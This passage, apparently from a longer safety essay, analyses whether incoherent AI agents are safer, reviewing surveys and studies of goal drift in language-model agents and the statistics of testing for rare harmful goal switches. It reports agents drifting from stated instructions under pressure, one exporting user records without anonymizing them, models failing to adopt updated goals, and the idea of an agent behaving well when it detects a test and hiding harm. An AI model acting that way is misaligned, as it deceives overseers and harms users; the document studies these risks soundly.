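Sohl-Dickstein recognized that an agent's effective power might be roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If capability rises tenfold while that fraction halves, the agent becomes five times as powerful. So more capable systems may be more dangerous even if they are less coherent.

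### A survey of intelligence and coherence

In 2023, Sohl-Dickstein surveyed 14 acquaintances with backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning to find out whether capable systems tend to be incoherent. Four of them drew up lists of 60 entities in total, five ranked the entities by intelligence and six ranked them by coherence. One of the five had also drawn up the list of organisms. The coherence question asked how well each entity's behavior could be explained as optimizing a single fixed utility function, and to what degree the entity was not "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

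To guard against some biases, the study kept participants unaware of the hypothesis, started the lists in random order, and had no one rank both intelligence and coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, and this held separately among living creatures, organizations and AI models. People judged AI models to be far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

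The survey measured opinions, not behavior, and the six people who ranked coherence often disagreed with one another. Some of the trend may arise because simple things are easier to describe. An oak tree appears to have one steady purpose because it does so little, but it wouldn't learn to pull a lever that gave it water. An intelligent animal acts in many more situations, so its behavior varies more even if its goals don't. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that sensible actions can look incoherent to an observer who doesn't understand them.

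The trend among organizations could also result from how they were selected. Suppose that half of all organizations are intelligent and half are coherent, independently of each other, and that organizations with neither quality never become well known. On a list of well-known organizations, half of the intelligent ones would then be coherent, but all of the unintelligent ones would be. Someone studying the list would wrongly conclude that intelligence reduces coherence.

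As cloned policies become more capable, they will probably switch goals less often at first. Their excess switching comes from missing information about goals, and a more capable clone with a longer memory can recover much of that information from its own past actions. The survey gives no reason to expect better clones to switch goals more often.

### Will developers leave agents incoherent?

Developers can also directly make a policy stick to a goal. Training with rewards made the wandering Minecraft clone work steadily toward a pickaxe, and a planner or a user can give a policy one goal and hold it fixed. Developers have good reason to do this, because an assistant that drops tasks halfway is not very useful.

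Commitment can come from a simple program outside the model. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked language-model agents to find 10, 25, 50 or 100 distinct items in a collection of code. An agent succeeded only if a checker accepted enough of them. Agents often submitted the same item twice or stopped early. With GPT-5.4, a plain agent succeeded in 30.6 percent of 36 tasks. Adding a controller that stored the agent's submissions and the pages it had seen, and kept it from stopping early, raised this to 69.4 percent. Preventing early stopping alone was not enough, because the agent still lost track of its progress. Two commercial coding agents, tested without this controller, solved many of the 50-item tasks but only 3 of the 9 with 100 items.

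Grace agrees that there are pressures toward goal-directed behavior but points out that nobody knows how strong they are. Disaster depends on how quickly a given system becomes more coherent and how much coherence it needs to be dangerous, and neither has been measured. An agent that tries to make itself consistent may also fail. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to like them equally, it now prefers bananas to pears, and its preferences are still circular.

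Grace also expects the market to favor AI systems that are not full maximizers. If full maximizers tend to cause great damage when their goals are slightly wrong, customers will suffer smaller versions of that damage and prefer less extreme systems. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Grace adds that people rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so there may be little demand for AI with very long-term goals. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that existing work answers the objections or that a slightly different argument for AI risk avoids them.

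If Grace is right, we should expect agents that keep their goals but don't maximize anything, such as a clone that always walks to the exit its user names, at the pace of the people it imitates. This counts against the premise that incoherence will last, but not against Grace's own case for safety. The house-tidying machine is safe because it acts only on its reflexes, and it tidies the house reliably. A steady agent that imitates ordinary behavior may therefore provide much of the safety that people hope to get from incoherence.

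### Goal drift in language-model agents

Researchers have tested the persistence of language-model agents more directly than that of cloned game or robot policies. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models run a simulated investment fund. They gave each model one goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model then traded for several simulated quarters while news articles and emails favored a competing goal, such as profit, but did not order it to switch. The drift score was the drop in the share of the budget spent on stocks that fitted the goal, compared with a run without pressure. A drop from 80 to 60 percent scored 0.2, and the highest possible score was 1.

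All four models drifted. The scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and the instructions stated it only briefly, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions. Telling the models to pursue only the stated goal reduced drift significantly.

In a harder test, the model first had to make profits for a while as a means of cutting emissions later, then recognize when to return to cutting emissions. Drift increased with the length of the profit-making period. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in what it bought across 240 runs, even after profit-making periods of 64 quarters, which filled more than 90,000 tokens (word pieces). Models were more likely to keep old stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones.

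Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. Replacing the detour with an equally long stretch of one repeated token removed most of the drift, so the length of the text was not the main cause. When they replaced the models' own messages during the detour with random sentences, drift increased with the number of such messages. They suggest that the models tend to continue whatever pattern they see in their past behavior, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

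In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. They then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. The instructions still stated the original goal, but several models continued GPT-4o mini's behavior, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. Most models recovered well after a similar handover in a simulated emergency room, where the task was to order patients in a queue.

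Menon and colleagues write that agents' inability to pursue goals steadily over long periods currently limits the risk of deception, and that agents without this weakness might also be harder to correct. Their results suggest that this limit is already weakening. Some models were also steady in an unhelpful way. When the researchers changed the instructions from pursuing profit to low emissions after 15 quarters, Qwen3-235B and the version of Sonnet 4.5 that doesn't reason before answering consistently failed to adopt the new goal.

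Goal drift can also favor some values over others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a standing instruction that favored one value over another, such as speed over security. Comments in the code contained arguments for the opposite value. When GPT-5 mini was instructed to favor speed and the comments supported security, it broke the instruction in none of the ten runs at the start but in all ten by the ninth task. When the values were reversed, it rarely broke the instruction. In another setup, Grok Code Fast 1 exported user records without anonymizing them after the comments included arguments that this would be useful.

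These agents drifted toward values the models already favored, whereas the corridor clone switched goals at random. Running the agent ten times and taking a vote wouldn't help when all ten runs make the same choice. An attacker who can write comments in the code can also push an agent toward values it already favors.

The most recent evidence points to steadier agents. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had four coding agents build 3D games from scratch, which took hours and about 1,000 model calls per game. Another language model sampled operations from each quarter of a run and judged that, over full runs, 96 to 100 percent of them still served the task. GPT-6.1 Sol departed from its initial plan more often near the end of large projects, but nearly all of this work still served the goal. Nobody tried to push the agents off course, so the result doesn't show whether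 they would resist such pressure.

These findings apply only partly to policies cloned from recordings. Language models first learn to predict human writing, which is a kind of cloning from people with different aims, but developers then train them to follow instructions. Every agent in these experiments also received its goal in words, while the clone in the corridor has no stated goal to drift from.

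A clone with memory uses its past actions as evidence of what it is doing, so if it takes over from someone who has wandered off task, accurate imitation would make it continue as people who wandered did. Researchers could test this on FDM-1, the computer-use model with the long memory. They could start it partway through recordings of a distracted user and a focused one, with the same program open in both, and compare how often it finishes the user's task. The language-model results suggest that stating a goal and training on it can reduce switching away from the task, but we can't tell from them how often a policy cloned from recordings would switch without a stated goal or that training.

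### Testing an agent that rarely goes wrong

Sohl-Dickstein's claim that incoherence gives adequate warning is true when the incoherence is frequent. Anyone who watches the Minecraft clone for an hour will notice that it abandons tasks. But if an agent switches to a harmful goal at random in 1 episode in 1,000, the probability of seeing n test episodes without a switch is 0.999ⁿ.

| Test episodes | Chance of seeing at least one harmful switch |
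|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

To rule out a harmful goal switch rate of 1 in 1,000 episodes with 95 percent confidence, a tester needs about 3,000 episodes without one. If one harmful switch occurs during testing, the number rises to about 4,750. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000 episodes without a harmful switch. An agent with a rate of 1 in 1,000 makes about 1,000 harmful switches in a million episodes.

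A consistent fault is much easier to find than a random one. A car that always turns into the wrong lane when it turns left will do so on its first left turn in testing. Engineers can repeat the fault at will, change something and see at once whether the change worked. After changing an agent with a random fault, they need another 3,000 clean episodes to find out. Random testing can also miss a consistent fault that appears only in rare conditions, but a tester who suspects the condition can create it.

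Goal switches also become less useful as a warning during development, because developers notice the frequent ones and train them away, leaving rare ones that tests tend to miss. The chance of a harmful switch then grows with longer use. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful switch in every ten minutes of work, its chance of at least one in a ten-hour day is about 6 percent.

Real agents have failed in a similar way. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of long-running agents, describes Vending-Bench, a test where language models run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model in some runs fell into a loop of bad decisions and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection to how full the model's memory was, so a tester couldn't have used that to predict them.

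Even when a switch occurs during a test, the tester may not recognize it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that testers have no standard criterion for goal drift. An agent that changes its priorities after new intelligence arrives may be adapting properly or may have misunderstood what its commander wanted. It is similarly hard to tell why a Minecraft player has abandoned a house, but in a military setting a wrong judgment could get people killed.

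Random errors have an advantage over consistent ones because repetition can cancel them. Suppose three copies of the agent vote on what to do, and each makes a particular harmful switch with probability 1 in 1,000, independently of the others. A majority will make that switch in only about 3 votes in a million. If the fault is consistent, all three copies agree on the wrong action and the vote doesn't prevent it.

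The copies usually share a network and see the same scene, so their errors are rarely independent. If something in the scene causes half of the switches and affects all three copies, voting only halves the failure rate. Voting also favors whatever most people did, good or bad. An action that a single copy takes 10 percent of the time wins a vote among three copies only about 3 percent of the time.

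Someone can ask an agent for a program three times and keep the version that works. When actions can't be undone, copies of the agent have to vote before it acts, and a car at a junction may not have time for that. In the five-cell corridor, having three copies vote before every step would cut the share of runs that turn around from 19 to 11 percent. From the middle cell, the vote would still be equally likely to go either way.

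Tests of incoherent agents are also more trustworthy in one respect. If harmful switches are random, an agent is as likely to make one during a test as in use, provided the tests resemble real use. A steady agent with a hidden wrong goal might behave well whenever it recognized a test, and then even a million clean episodes would be little evidence that it was safe. Menon and colleagues saw signs in some transcripts that the models knew they were being tested. The greater reliability of tests on incoherent agents is the strongest point in favor of Sohl-Dickstein's view, because consistent faults are easy to detect only when the agent doesn't hide them.

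Whether incoherence is worth having therefore depends largely on how likely testing is to miss a wrong goal. Suppose again that an agent will run a million times, and that every harmful run does the same damage. The agent that switches goals at random has about 1,000 harmful runs. A steady agent with a wrong goal might have a million. If the chance that testing misses such a goal is 1 in 1,000, the two agents do the same expected damage. If the chance is higher, the incoherent agent is safer.

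This estimate could be too high or too low. If the harm were visible, people would probably stop a steady agent after its first few harmful runs, and it would do much less damage than estimated. But a steady agent could also build each harmful act on the last, or hide the harm until nobody could stop it, and then it could do far more damage than a million separate accidents.
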